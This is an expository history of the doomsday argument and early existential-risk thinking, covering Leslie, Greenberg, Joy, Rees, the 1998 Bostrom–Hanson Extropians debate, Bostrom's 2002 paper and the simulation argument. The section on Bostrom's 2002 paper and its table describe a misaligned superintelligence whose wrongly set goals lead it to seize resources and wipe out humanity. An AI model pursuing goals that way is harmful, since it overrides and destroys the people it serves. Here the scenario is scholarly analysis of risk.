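Reviewers tended to judge Leslie's survey of dangers separately from the doomsday argument. In *Doom soon?*, Tännsjö (1997) was sympathetic to the book's main point but found the doomsday argument unconvincing, while the philosopher Antony Flew thought it "manifestly valid".

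Mark Greenberg criticised the argument in detail in the London Review of Books. If an urn holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls, he points out, drawing ball 3 favours the smaller number only under two conditions. First, every ball in the urn must have the same chance of selection. If balls 11 to 100 are so heavy that they sink out of reach, ball 3 is as likely to be drawn from an urn with 100 balls as from one with 10. Second, ball 3 must be certain to be in the urn if there are only ten balls. If the ten could instead be any of the balls numbered 1 to 100, there is a one in ten chance that ball 3 is among them, and a one in ten chance of drawing it if it is. The overall chance of drawing ball 3 is then one in a hundred, the same as with 100 balls.

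Greenberg argues that human births cannot meet both conditions. If you could have been born at any point in history, you might have been one of the people who exist only if humanity lasts a long time, so you were not certain to exist in a short history. If the first 100 billion people would have been the same people however long humanity lasts, you never had a chance of being born later. He concludes that, on either view, your birth rank is no evidence of how long humanity will last.

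Leslie replied that you do exist, so the only relevant question is how likely it is that someone born human would live in the twentieth century. This amounts to assuming SSA. Greenberg is right that probability theory alone does not justify that assumption, but his first alternative, in which you are more likely to exist if there are more humans, is close to SIA. Leslie and Greenberg had reached the dispute that already divided Bostrom and his critics, though by a different route.

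Greenberg was also right about Leslie's language. Leslie often called an early position in history "exceptional" and a more central one "ordinary", which wrongly suggests that the argument favours whichever future puts us nearer the middle. Suppose your name is the 20th drawn from a hat that holds either 20 names or 40. This favours 20 names by two to one, even though you would be last of the 20 but in the middle of the 40.

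A less convincing objection is that the argument can never lower the probability of doom, because people at any date would reach the same conclusion. That is true of "doom soon", since "soon" means a later date for each generation, but a high enough birth rank would rule out any particular total number of humans.

More recent specialists in extinction risk have also been critical. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) assessed the methods behind 67 published estimates of catastrophic risks. They rated the doomsday argument and similar methods very low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and practical usefulness, but high for accessibility, since anyone can apply them. They thought such arguments could still help people choose a prior where evidence is scarce and gave Leslie as an example, but he chose his prior by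 surveying the dangers and applied the argument afterwards.

### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought Leslie's estimate to the technology world. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics endangered humanity because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

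Joy traced his alarm to a conversation in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become robots or merge with them. He then read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought robots would eventually succeed us. Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would make intelligent robots possible. He called on researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

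Late in the essay, Joy asks how high the risk of extinction is. He writes that Leslie "has studied this question" and put the risk at "at least 30 percent", but does not mention that this estimate covers five centuries. The only other estimate he gives is Kurzweil's, that we have a better than even chance of "making it through".

Joy discusses the doomsday argument only in footnote 9, where he quotes Leslie's admission that it "doesn't generate any risk estimates just by itself" and is only a reason to revise estimates based on particular dangers. But Joy also writes that the probability of extinction is "substantially higher" if we accept the argument, which implies that the 30 per cent does not yet include it. By Leslie's account to Smith, the 30 per cent already includes the argument. A reader who followed Joy and raised the odds by Leslie's factor of eight a second time would get a risk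 of about 78 per cent.

Someone who read only the main text would have thought that 30 per cent was the result of a study of technological dangers, but Leslie had estimated 5 per cent from his study of those dangers. Joy's case for caution does not depend on the number, though, because he argued from self-replication and roboticists' own predictions.

### Martin Rees and the chance of surviving the century

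The astronomer Martin Rees had known of the doomsday argument from the start. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalls first presenting it some forty years earlier, at a Cambridge meeting that Rees, a former classmate, had organised. Rees (2003) gave the argument a chapter, "The doomsday philosophers", in *Our final hour*, published in Britain as *Our Final Century*.

The blog post *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles* (2004) quotes the chapter at length. Rees favours a final total of 100 billion people over a total in the trillions because the smaller number would put us about halfway through, which he describes as unsurprising. Greenberg's names-in-a-hat example shows why this explanation of the argument is misleading.

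Rees did not endorse the argument. It reminded him of George Orwell's remark that only an intellectual could believe something so foolish, but he admitted that "pinpointing an explicit flaw is not a trivial exercise". His pessimism came mainly from terrorism, accidents and the spread of dangerous knowledge. Campbell (2003), in *Our Final Century*, notes the book's grim consolation that if these nearer dangers destroy us, technology will never advance far enough for supercomputers to take over.

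Rees's best-known estimate also changed as others repeated it. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes him as giving odds "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive the century. Bostrom later cited this as an estimate of whether "we" would survive, although a civilisation can collapse without the species dying out. He also warned that such alarming figures might reflect publication bias, since people who think the dangers are severe are more likely to write books about them.

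### The Uncertain Future

Leslie, Joy and Rees all appeared in *Uncertain Future*, a web-based forecasting tool from the Singularity Institute. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied the prospect of advanced AI. Its team wrote most of the tool in the summer of 2008, and the institute announced the release on 12 December 2009.

The tool estimated when human-level AI might arrive. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) explains that users gave separate probabilities for questions such as how long computer chips would keep improving, how much computing power modeling a brain would take, and whether a war or other disaster would interrupt progress. The program combined these into a range of possible dates. Users could read what experts had said beside each question.

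One question was how likely it was that a disaster unrelated to nuclear weapons would set back progress towards human-level AI by decades or centuries. The tool's makers listed the doomsday argument, citing Leslie's book, as a reason for a higher answer. They also listed Joy's essay and Rees's 50 per cent figure, which they described as the odds of human extinction. The tool therefore used the doomsday argument as a reason to expect AI later, not as evidence about whether AI would be dangerous.

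The entry on the doomsday argument gave a 0.4 to 0.8 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and restated this as 0.67 to 1.3 per cent per decade. These figures differ by a factor of about ten. With roughly six decades left before 2070, the first implies only 0.07 to 0.13 per cent per decade, while the second implies about 4 to 8 per cent by 2070. If the risk is constant over five centuries, Leslie's original estimate of 5 per cent implies about 0.6 per cent by 2070, which fits the smaller figure, and his estimate of 30 per cent after the doomsday argument implies about 4 per cent, which fits the larger one. The match may be a coincidence, and the most likely explanation for the discrepancy is a misplaced decimal point.

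The entry also assumed that a small total number of humans would mean a disaster that delays AI. But if AI itself ends human history, the total could be small without any delay to AI.

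## The 1998 debate on the Extropians mailing list

Leslie's book also set off a three-week debate on the Extropians mailing list, whose subscribers hoped technology would let humans outgrow their biological limits. On 12 August 1998 a subscriber named Doug Bailey recommended the book in an offshoot of a thread about two groups that wanted humanity to die out for the sake of the planet. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, replied the same day that the doomsday argument was probably the most important thing to happen in philosophy for a long time, and that every self-respecting transhumanist ought to have an opinion on it. His main opponent was Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later a well-known economist.

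### Bostrom's 1996 paper

Bostrom had already set out his case in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, which he dated 1996 but kept revising until at least 1997. He begins with a thought experiment in which you are in an isolation chamber, have forgotten your birth rank, and think a small total number of humans and a large one are equally probable. If you learned that your rank was higher than the small total, you would know that the large one was correct. Learning that your rank was lower must therefore favour the small total, because otherwise the evidence could only ever shift your belief towards the large one. We have always known our rank roughly, but Bostrom argued that most people had never taken it into account when thinking about the future.

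He tests this reasoning with four buildings of 100 floors. Three have a sleeper on every floor, and one has sleepers only on its first three floors. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. You wake up on the second floor. A doomsday-style calculation starts with odds of 3 to 1 that your building is full. It then multiplies those odds by 3/100, the chance that a random occupant of a full building is on the first three floors, which lowers the probability to 8 per cent. But 300 of the 303 sleepers were in full buildings, so waking up at all makes the odds 100 to 1. Learning that you are on the second floor brings the odds back to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Anyone who bet on 8 per cent would lose money over many repetitions.

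Leslie accepted this as a model of human history only if the experiment took place once. Bostrom thought the number of repetitions was irrelevant. In his view, 75 per cent is correct because there are people outside the chosen building, who exist whichever building the experimenter picks. If humans are the only intelligent species, human history has no such outsiders, and the doomsday shift remains unless one accepts SIA.

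The paper barely connects the argument to particular technologies. In one parenthesis, Bostrom mentions warfare, plagues, runaway global warming and high-energy experiments as dangers to consider when choosing a prior. He brings up computers only because our possible successors, which Moravec called our "mind children", make it unclear who counts as human, and he does not suggest that computers might kill us.

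### The list and its readers

The Extropy Institute ran the list and kept a public archive of it. Its *New address/phone, info update* (1998) also advertised regional lists and forums on subjects such as life extension and mind uploading (copying a mind into a computer). The movement was small. In October 1998 the institute's president, Max More, hoped the next conference would set a record by attracting 200 transhumanists. He was wary of predictions of disaster, and The Observer (1995) reported his complaint that environmental activists often exaggerated them on purpose.

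Many subscribers looked forward to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. A week before the debate, a subscriber called Entropyfoe quoted Bostrom's remark that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, by gradually improving their brains or by uploading (*Super intelligences*, 1998).

The doomsday argument was unwelcome to Extropians because it counts most heavily against futures with enormous populations. In July 1997 Bostrom told the list that it might refute the core of the transhumanist world-view. Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on encryption, had been trying to reconcile the two since reading Leslie's book. In December 1996 he suggested that almost everyone in the future might be a "mental descendant" of someone alive today, with memories reaching back to our time.

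### Hanson's objections and the amnesia heuristic

On 14 August Hanson wrote that he had spent 24 hours reconsidering the argument, and he posted four objections. He thought it predicted "change" in our descendants, but not necessarily doom. He also thought people were choosing the reference class unfairly by taking the last big increase in intelligence and counting everything at least as clever as themselves. He added that the effect was usually small, and that it vanished under SIA, which he found more reasonable.

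Bostrom replied the next day. He suspected that "metamorphosis, not doom" was a viable interpretation, but pointed out that it was bad news for anyone who hoped to survive into the posthuman world. He had once thought that SIA refuted the argument, but now believed SIA had serious problems. On 16 August Hanson accepted one of these, that SIA favours an infinite universe. Bostrom answered that SIA makes an infinite universe certain if one is possible, and suggested that physicists would be hard to convince of this.

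They also disagreed about the size of the effect. Suppose every total up to some maximum, U, is equally probable, and your birth rank is r. When U is much larger than r, the argument divides the expected total by about:

½ × ln(U / r)

Bostrom pointed out that this has no upper limit, and Hanson rightly replied that logarithms grow very slowly. The expected total falls tenfold only if U is about 500 million times your rank, or some 50 billion billion people. That is far too many for Earth, but not for the colonised galaxy that many transhumanists hoped for.

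Finney wrote on 14 August that he had often convinced himself he had refuted the argument, "only to decide on further consideration that it is more difficult than it seems". His latest attempt was to say that our generation is unusual because it lives just when people have discovered the argument, and that every species must have such a generation. Bostrom replied that this amounts to limiting the reference class to people who know the argument. The argument would then predict only that few people will know it in future, perhaps because they lose interest.

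Damien Sullivan complained that the doomsday argument would lead people at any date to expect humanity to die out soon. Bostrom had already answered this on 13 August. He wrote that the argument would have misled cavemen, but that a larger fraction of all people will be right if everyone uses it than if everyone rejects it.

Bostrom proposed the "amnesia heuristic" for choosing the reference class. You can imagine forgetting your birthday, and you would then think the probability that you were born in March was about 1/12. So people born in other months belong in your reference class. But you cannot imagine forgetting everything except that you are a material object, because whatever remained would no longer be you. He doubted that you could forget whether you were a human or a flatworm.

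Hanson objected on 24 August that he could not forget enough to wonder whether he was "a Martian living on Hermes in 2200" and still be Robin Hanson. Bostrom conceded the next day that the heuristic gradually breaks down in such cases, and said that it sets only a lower bound on the reference class. The heuristic therefore doesn't clearly establish whether the class includes posthumans, the question that mattered most to the list's members.

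### Universes full of stones

Hanson wanted to describe the world without giving observers a special place in it. On 18 August, in *Doomsday Example*, he divided each possible universe into slots of space and time, each of which might hold a rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. He gave every slot the same prior probability of being the one "I" occupy, which meant that he could have been a rock.

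Bostrom answered on 24 August with an example in which a small parent universe produces a thousand others at random. Each has a 10 per cent chance of containing only ten humans, and a 90 per cent chance of containing ten humans and a trillion trillion stones. About 90 per cent of humans will therefore live in universes with stones, so if you know only that you are human, you should be 90 per cent confident that you do too. Bostrom thought Hanson could not get this answer. If stones were in your reference class, you would almost certainly have been a stone in any universe that had them, so being human would suggest a universe without them.

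Hanson replied the same day that he also got 90 per cent. If exactly 100 universes lack stones and 900 have them, there are 1,000 human slots without stones and 9,000 with them. Every slot is equally probable, so the answer is 9,000 out of 10,000, however many stones there are.

Bostrom then asked what happens if the number of universes with stones is uncertain. By 28 August they were discussing just two universes, with a separate fair coin toss determining whether each has stones. The table shows the results for a very large number of stones.

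| | Stones in neither | Stones in one | Stones in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances from the fair coin | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Bostrom's method without stones in the class, once you know you are human | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Bostrom's method with stones in the class, once you know you are human | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Hanson's method, before you know you are human | almost 0% | 50% | 50% |
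| Hanson's method, once you know you are human | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Bostrom and Hanson disagreed about where to apply the prior. Bostrom assigned a probability to each whole world and then divided it among the members of the reference class, so he had to exclude stones to get a sensible answer. Hanson assigned probabilities directly to slots, so a world with more slots was more probable from the start. His method extends SIA from observers to all matter, and the number of stones cancels out in the same way. Hanson complained that Bostrom was "confusing priors on universes with priors on states", and Bostrom replied on 29 August that one cannot choose the two independently.

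Bostrom also said that Hanson must believe the fair coin was almost certain to produce stones every time, which is an exaggeration. Before you know you are human, Hanson's method gives a probability of one half to stones in both universes, and for a thousand tosses it predicts an average of 500.5 universes with stones instead of 500. If there is only one toss, the method does make stones almost certain, which is odd for a fair coin.

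Bostrom raised a stronger objection about the word "I". He asked what could make it true, in a world containing only an apple and a pear, that Hanson was the apple and Bostrom the pear. Hanson had no good answer, but he did not need one to resist the doomsday argument. As Bostrom himself pointed out on 24 August, Hanson could limit the reference class to observers and still cancel the argument by accepting SIA.

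### Hanson's essay and closing message

The stones example could not settle the dispute about doomsday, because every universe in it has the same number of humans. In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, an essay dated 27 August, Hanson considered four universes in which the number varies, including one that never has any humans. If you learn that you are a human living at time 3, an ordinary calculation gives each of the other three universes a probability of one third, because each has exactly one slot that fits this description. The doomsday method first divides each universe's prior probability among its humans and posthumans, so the universe with the fewest of them, of these three, gets the highest probability.

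| What happens to humans | Human slots | Posthuman slots | Ordinary method | Doomsday method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They quickly die out | 1 | 0 | 33% | 68% |
| They displace other animals, then die out | 3 | 0 | 33% | 23% |
| They give rise to spacefaring posthumans | 3 | 4 | 33% | 10% |

Hanson gave the probability of quick extinction as 72 per cent, but his own formula, 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/7), gives 68. The figure falls to 60 per cent if only humans count. If monkeys count too, it falls to 32 per cent, which removes the doomsday shift. His own method of equal slots also gives one third.

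He also described how forecasters ordinarily reason. Suppose population grows exponentially until doom strikes at 10^d people, with d equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. From today's population of about 10^10, forecasters would infer only that d is at least 10, so their median forecast would be another 100,000-fold growth. The doomsday method would also weight each value of d by roughly 1/10^d, because the number of people who ever live is roughly proportional to the final population, and this would reduce the median growth to about twofold.

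Hanson thought the amnesia chamber was the wrong place to apply such a prior. "After all, I don't have amnesia," he concluded in *Doomsday Closing Argument*, posted on 30 August. He imagined someone who wakes up hung over in a hotel room, knowing only that they are a musician on tour. In his example, a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, and they spend three times as many days in hotels as the others, so there is a 50 per cent chance that this musician is one of them. Amnesia should therefore make a person more optimistic. An amnesiac who then learns that they live early in human history should become more pessimistic, but only enough to return to the ordinary forecast.

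This is a good reply to the amnesia chamber. Bostrom's thought experiment shows that learning your rank should make you less hopeful than you were in the chamber, but not that your hopes in the chamber should have matched the ordinary prior. Bostrom's objection about infinite universes remained, and Hanson admitted in the essay that he had no solution to it.

On 31 August Bostrom described their disagreement over SIA as one of degree. He also denied that the doomsday argument shows doom to be near. He wrote that it limits which views of the future are tenable, and that some of the remaining views might fit the transhumanist vision. Hanson answered that he rejected the doomsday argument but not anthropic reasoning, which he had used in one of his papers.

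### How far the debate touched AI

AI came up as a way to escape the argument. On 12 August a subscriber named Mark suggested that if uploading proved easier than building AI, many future superintelligences would be people already alive. Taking the idea to extremes, he added that he must be the person fated to become the first superintelligence and take over the universe. Bostrom replied the next day that someone with such a long life ahead should expect to find themselves at a late stage of it, and that finding yourself at an early stage might even be evidence that there will never be such a "Superbeing". On 14 August he restated the point in terms of observer-moments, arguing that if they all belong to one reference class, superbeings probably do not have vastly more of them than humans do.

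That was the closest anyone came to a conclusion about machines, and it concerned how many such minds there would be, not whether they would be dangerous. It also depended on biological and "postbio" minds belonging in the same class. Bostrom told Hanson that this was unclear, and that there might be a "loophole for the transhumanist" if the two kinds differ fundamentally. In the same message he gave examples of how doom might come early: meteorites, germ warfare, "black goo" (destructive nanomachines) and vacuum decay (the change in empty space that Leslie had listed). He did not mention AI. Neither he nor Hanson argued in the exchange that machines might cause human extinction, although both later wrote a good deal about the risks of AI.

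The list discussed superintelligence separately from the doomsday debate. On 17 August, in the middle of that debate, Hanson invited subscribers to a discussion, to run from 6 to 19 September, of the singularity, the writer Vernor Vinge's term for the upheaval he expected from greater-than-human intelligence (*Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a subscriber who later co-founded the Singularity Institute and became one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI could kill everyone, wrote on 8 September that some generation would eventually face a choice between singularity and extinction. His reason was that powerful forces were making the world increasingly unstable, not that we live early in human history.

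Searches of the archive found no message from Yudkowsky in the August debate. His earliest comment they found on the doomsday argument is from March 1999, when he objected that every earlier generation to use it would have been wrong. He then said he did not know whether he accepted it.

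## Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) ranked AI fourth among the ways intelligent life from Earth might suddenly end. He had not mentioned AI when he told the Extropians in 1998 how doom might come early. The paper, published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* while he was at Yale, gave the subject its name. It also put anthropic arguments and dangerous AI into one framework, although his case for worrying about AI did not depend on the anthropic arguments.

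### The definition and the four classes

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal. Its outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

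The second half of the definition also covers disasters that kill nobody. If a world government permanently stopped technological progress, that would be an existential disaster even if everyone lived comfortably. The second half also makes the definition depend on values, because judging how much potential humanity has lost requires deciding which futures are worth having.

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". AI appears in every class. He uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

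| Class | What happens | How AI could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly, through an accident or deliberate destruction | A superintelligence with badly chosen goals kills everyone |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | A superintelligence of a limited kind holds humanity back indefinitely |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives but achieves only a tiny part of what is possible and desirable | A superintelligence carries out faulty goals, or the narrow values of the few people who control it |
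| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually loses what we value | Machine minds that only compete displace those that spend some of their resources on things like play |

The AI crunch comes from a footnote, in which Bostrom doubted whether it belonged among the crunches. He called it a "whimper", but the note is attached to his list of crunches, so this is probably a slip. He thought there was very little chance of a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human intelligence, the disaster most familiar from films.

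### The ranking of bangs

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he meant the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim.

| | Bang | Main reason or comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Self-replicating robots could eat the biosphere, and they seem easier to build than a defence against them |
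| 2 | Nuclear war | Nobody can be sure that anyone would survive, and future arsenals could be larger than those of the Cold War |
| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation in which we live | Almost all minds like ours may be simulated ones |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers might give it the wrong goals |
| 5 | Genetically engineered disease | A virus could combine a long latency with high mortality |
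| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Careful engineering could prevent it, but military users might not be careful |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Nobody should be confident of having thought of everything |
| 8 | Physics disaster | Experiments might reveal dangerous phenomena that nobody has predicted |
| 9 | Natural disease | Travel and crowded cities help infections spread |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet | A body at least 1 km across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years |
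| 11 | Runaway global warming | Technology will probably be able to counter it in time |

The third entry rests on an anthropic argument. Future civilisations may have enough computing power to run many detailed simulations of their ancestors. If they do, most minds like ours could be simulated, and ours may be among them. Whoever runs the simulation could then end it, perhaps because of something we do. Bostrom expected some readers to find it frivolous to list this risk next to nuclear war. He answered that such judgements should rest on "reasons rather than untutored intuition", and that it would be intellectually dishonest to leave the possibility out until someone refuted the argument.

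This is a good reason to list a simulation shutdown, but not to rank it third. The probability of a shutdown is the probability that we live in a simulation, multiplied by the probability that someone will end it if we do. Bostrom estimates neither. If the first were 20 per cent and the second 1 per cent, the risk would be only 0.2 per cent. A shutdown also may not fit his definition of existential risk. If the simulators are descendants of people like us, intelligent life from the original Earth has already reached posthumanity and could continue after our simulation ended.

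### The argument about superintelligence

In the fourth entry, a single short paragraph, Bostrom writes that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to wipe out humanity. He assumes without argument that its intellectual advantage would give it the power to do so.

Bostrom illustrates the mistake with a machine whose makers turn a subgoal, which is worth achieving only for some further purpose, into a "supergoal", which is an end in itself. People usually want the answer to a mathematical problem because it will be useful or interesting to them. A machine whose only goal was to find the answer would have no reason to spare anything it could use to do so. Bostrom's machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question.

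Bostrom refers readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis, and Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, say the passage echoes Yudkowsky's ideas. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a later version of the work Bostrom cited, has a section on this kind of failure called "Subgoal Stomp". The example may be even older. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a version in which someone asks an AI to prove a famous proposition about prime numbers, and suggests that the idea may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

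This argument depends on how hard it is to specify goals correctly and how much power intelligence confers. It doesn't depend on where or when we exist as observers, so someone who rejected both SSA and SIA, or who had no idea how many people had ever been born, could assess it just as well. Reaching the third entry on the list, however, requires a rule for reasoning about which observer one is likely to be.

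Bostrom uses anthropic reasoning in an appendix, where he explains how machine minds might bring about a whimper. He warns that the history of life on Earth, in which simple organisms gave rise to complex ones, is weak evidence that evolution usually works this way, because observers would look back on such a history however rare it was. This removes one reason to be optimistic about how machine minds would evolve. He has other reasons for pessimism: such minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and competition between them might not reward anything we value.

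Bostrom did not conclude that people should delay superintelligence. He thought they would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would reduce other risks. For instance, it could speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the period in which destructive nanobots existed without adequate defences.

### Direct and indirect methods

Bostrom describes two ways of estimating our chances of avoiding existential disaster. The direct way is to give each possible disaster a probability, add these up, and subtract the total from one. This is exact only if at most one of the disasters can happen, or if each probability is the chance of that disaster happening first. Five independent risks of 10 per cent each add up to 50 per cent, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

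The indirect way starts from general features of our situation, and has the advantage of requiring few guesses about future technology. One such feature is the absence of visible aliens, the basis of the Fermi paradox. It suggests a Great Filter, a very improbable step somewhere between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation that others could detect. If that step is still ahead of us, we are in danger. Bostrom thought that what we know about evolution was consistent with the step being behind us, and concluded that Great Filter arguments "cannot tell us very much" about our prospects. But he added that traces of independent life on another planet would be bad news.

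Bostrom then discussed observation selection effects. He wrote that the doomsday argument may be sound in theory, but that applying it to our own case would be a mistake because some of the conditions for doing so do not hold. He also warned against treating humanity's survival so far as proof that we are hard to kill, because observers will always find that their own ancestors survived.

Bostrom drew a stronger conclusion from the simulation argument. He argued that people who deny that they live in a simulation must accept either that we are almost certain never to become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains individuals who run large numbers of ancestor simulations. He thought this ruled out many hopeful futures. In particular, it made a posthuman world with many free individuals who have large resources and human-like motives less likely, presumably because some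 of them would want to run such simulations.

### The figure of 25 per cent

After reviewing both kinds of evidence, Bostrom writes that it "would be misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He calls this his subjective opinion and gives no calculation or time limit. The figure is not comparable with Leslie's 30 per cent, which was for extinction alone and covered five centuries.

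Bostrom says that the indirect arguments "add important constraints" but that he has no room to elaborate. Beard and colleagues inferred that he started from a prior based on the doomsday argument and similar arguments, which they call analytical arguments, and then adjusted it to fit the balance of evidence. That is possible, but Bostrom never states such a prior, and he describes the indirect arguments as an addition to the direct assessment. Beard and colleagues classed the figure as an individual judgement, a type of estimate that they rated very low for its handling of uncertainty.

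A probability of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3. The table shows how much the indirect arguments would have had to raise the odds to reach that level, depending on the probability from the direct assessment alone.

| Direct assessment alone | Odds | Factor needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | about 6.3 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | about 1.3 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 1 |

By Bostrom's account, the doomsday argument contributes nothing to this factor and the Great Filter contributes very little. The simulation argument could supply all of it. The first of its two alternatives is that humanity never becomes posthuman, which is by definition a bang or a crunch. Someone who was 25 per cent confident in that alternative would therefore reach Bostrom's figure without considering any weapon or machine. But the argument doesn't determine how to divide one's confidence between the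 alternatives. Someone who thinks posthumans would have no interest in simulating their ancestors can accept the argument and leave their estimate of the risk unchanged. So the paper is compatible with a large contribution from anthropic reasoning or with none.

The direct and indirect methods also overlap. A direct assessment would include the risk that we live in a simulation that gets shut down, and the simulation argument is also one of the indirect constraints. Anyone combining the two methods would have to avoid counting the same reasoning twice.

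Bostrom thought that technology creates the most serious risks of the next couple of centuries because humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with new technologies. He writes that "we base this assertion on direct considerations" and leaves open whether indirect ones support it. Indirect considerations might even weaken it, because if our survival is unreliable evidence of safety, natural hazards may be more dangerous than they look, and technology would then account for a smaller share of the total risk. Bostrom recognised this possibility, but thought nobody could settle it without first solving the problem of the reference class.

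His practical advice does not depend on the exact figure. He thought even a risk of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. He proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one that avoids existential disaster.

### What later writers kept and dropped

Beard and Torres date the start of existential risk studies as a unified field to this paper, and call its definition perhaps the most canonical. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom kept maxipok and changed the definition only slightly, to specify "premature" extinction and the loss of potential for "desirable future development". He replaced the categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He described estimates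 of 10 to 20 per cent existential risk this century as fairly typical. His opening case for taking the risk seriously relies on humanity's record of surviving natural hazards, the lack of such a record for new technologies, and above all how much is at stake.

Some authors now use "existential risk" more narrowly. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* treats it as interchangeable with the risk of extinction, which leaves out most of Bostrom's shrieks, such as a future in which people survive but an AI with faulty goals runs the world.

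The argument from mistaken goals became much more prominent. In 2002 Bostrom ranked superintelligence below nanotechnology and nuclear war, but by 2020, according to Beard and colleagues, many scholars of existential risk considered AI the most significant threat. Beard and Torres report that many effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most effective ways to do good, gave priority to building a superintelligence whose values match ours. They did so largely because the problem was neglected and seemed tractable, not necessarily because they thought AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Beard and Torres add that the movement's approach to probability favoured even very limited evidence over considerations such as the doomsday argument.

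Later estimates of the danger from AI did not come from Bostrom's indirect methods either. All the sources on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They knew of only one person who had used the Great Filter or the simulation argument to produce a definite figure for existential risk, the statistician Robert Pisani, in an unpublished 2006 paper on the Fermi paradox.

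## The simulation argument

Bostrom's 2002 paper ranked the shutdown of a simulation we live in third among the ways humanity might suddenly end, but only sketched the reasoning. He published the full argument the following year. It holds that at least one of three claims is true: civilisations like ours almost never reach technological maturity, those that do almost never run ancestor simulations, or we almost certainly live in one. An ancestor simulation is a computer model of a civilisation's own past, detailed enough for the people in it to be conscious.

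### Moravec and Tipler

Hans Moravec had already argued that we are probably simulated. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec 1992) imagined machines spreading through space and turning its matter into computers. Moravec estimated that a person and their immediate surroundings would take up about 10¹⁸ bits, and that the solar system's matter, at one bit per hundred atoms, could store 10³⁰ cities of a million people each. If the minds on such computers devoted even a tiny part of their effort to the human past, they would replay our whole history many times, and he thought the present moment "almost certainly is" one of the replays. He published the essay in March 1993 in *Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine.

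Moravec repeated the point in a 1995 *Wired* interview, quoted by Elon University, saying that robots will re-create us any number of times, while the original world exists at most once. The interviewer, Charles Platt, later complained in Boing Boing's *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation* (2007) that Bostrom's concept was identical to Moravec's. The complaint is only partly fair, because Moravec assumed that machines would last and would replay the past, while Bostrom also asked what follows if they don't.

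Frank Tipler proposed that our universe is a program running on a computer in another universe. In *Universe creation on a computer*, McCabe argues that this hypothesis makes testable predictions but cannot be true, because nobody could exist inside a digital simulation.

### From computing power to three alternatives

Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, recalls working out the structure of the argument one evening at the gym. He first aimed it at his fellow transhumanists. According to the abstract of a draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), unless we live in a simulation ourselves, the "transhumanist dogma" that we have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who run ancestor simulations is false. An early version leaked to the Extropians mailing list before Bostrom announced the finished paper there in *New website* (2001). The published version, *Are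 you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), changed "dogma" to "belief" and thanked Hanson, Finney, Leslie and Yudkowsky, among others.

Bostrom assumes in the paper that a computer could be conscious. His argument requires only that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the computations of a human brain in enough detail, for instance down to single synapses. It doesn't require the stronger claim that anything that behaves like a person has experiences.

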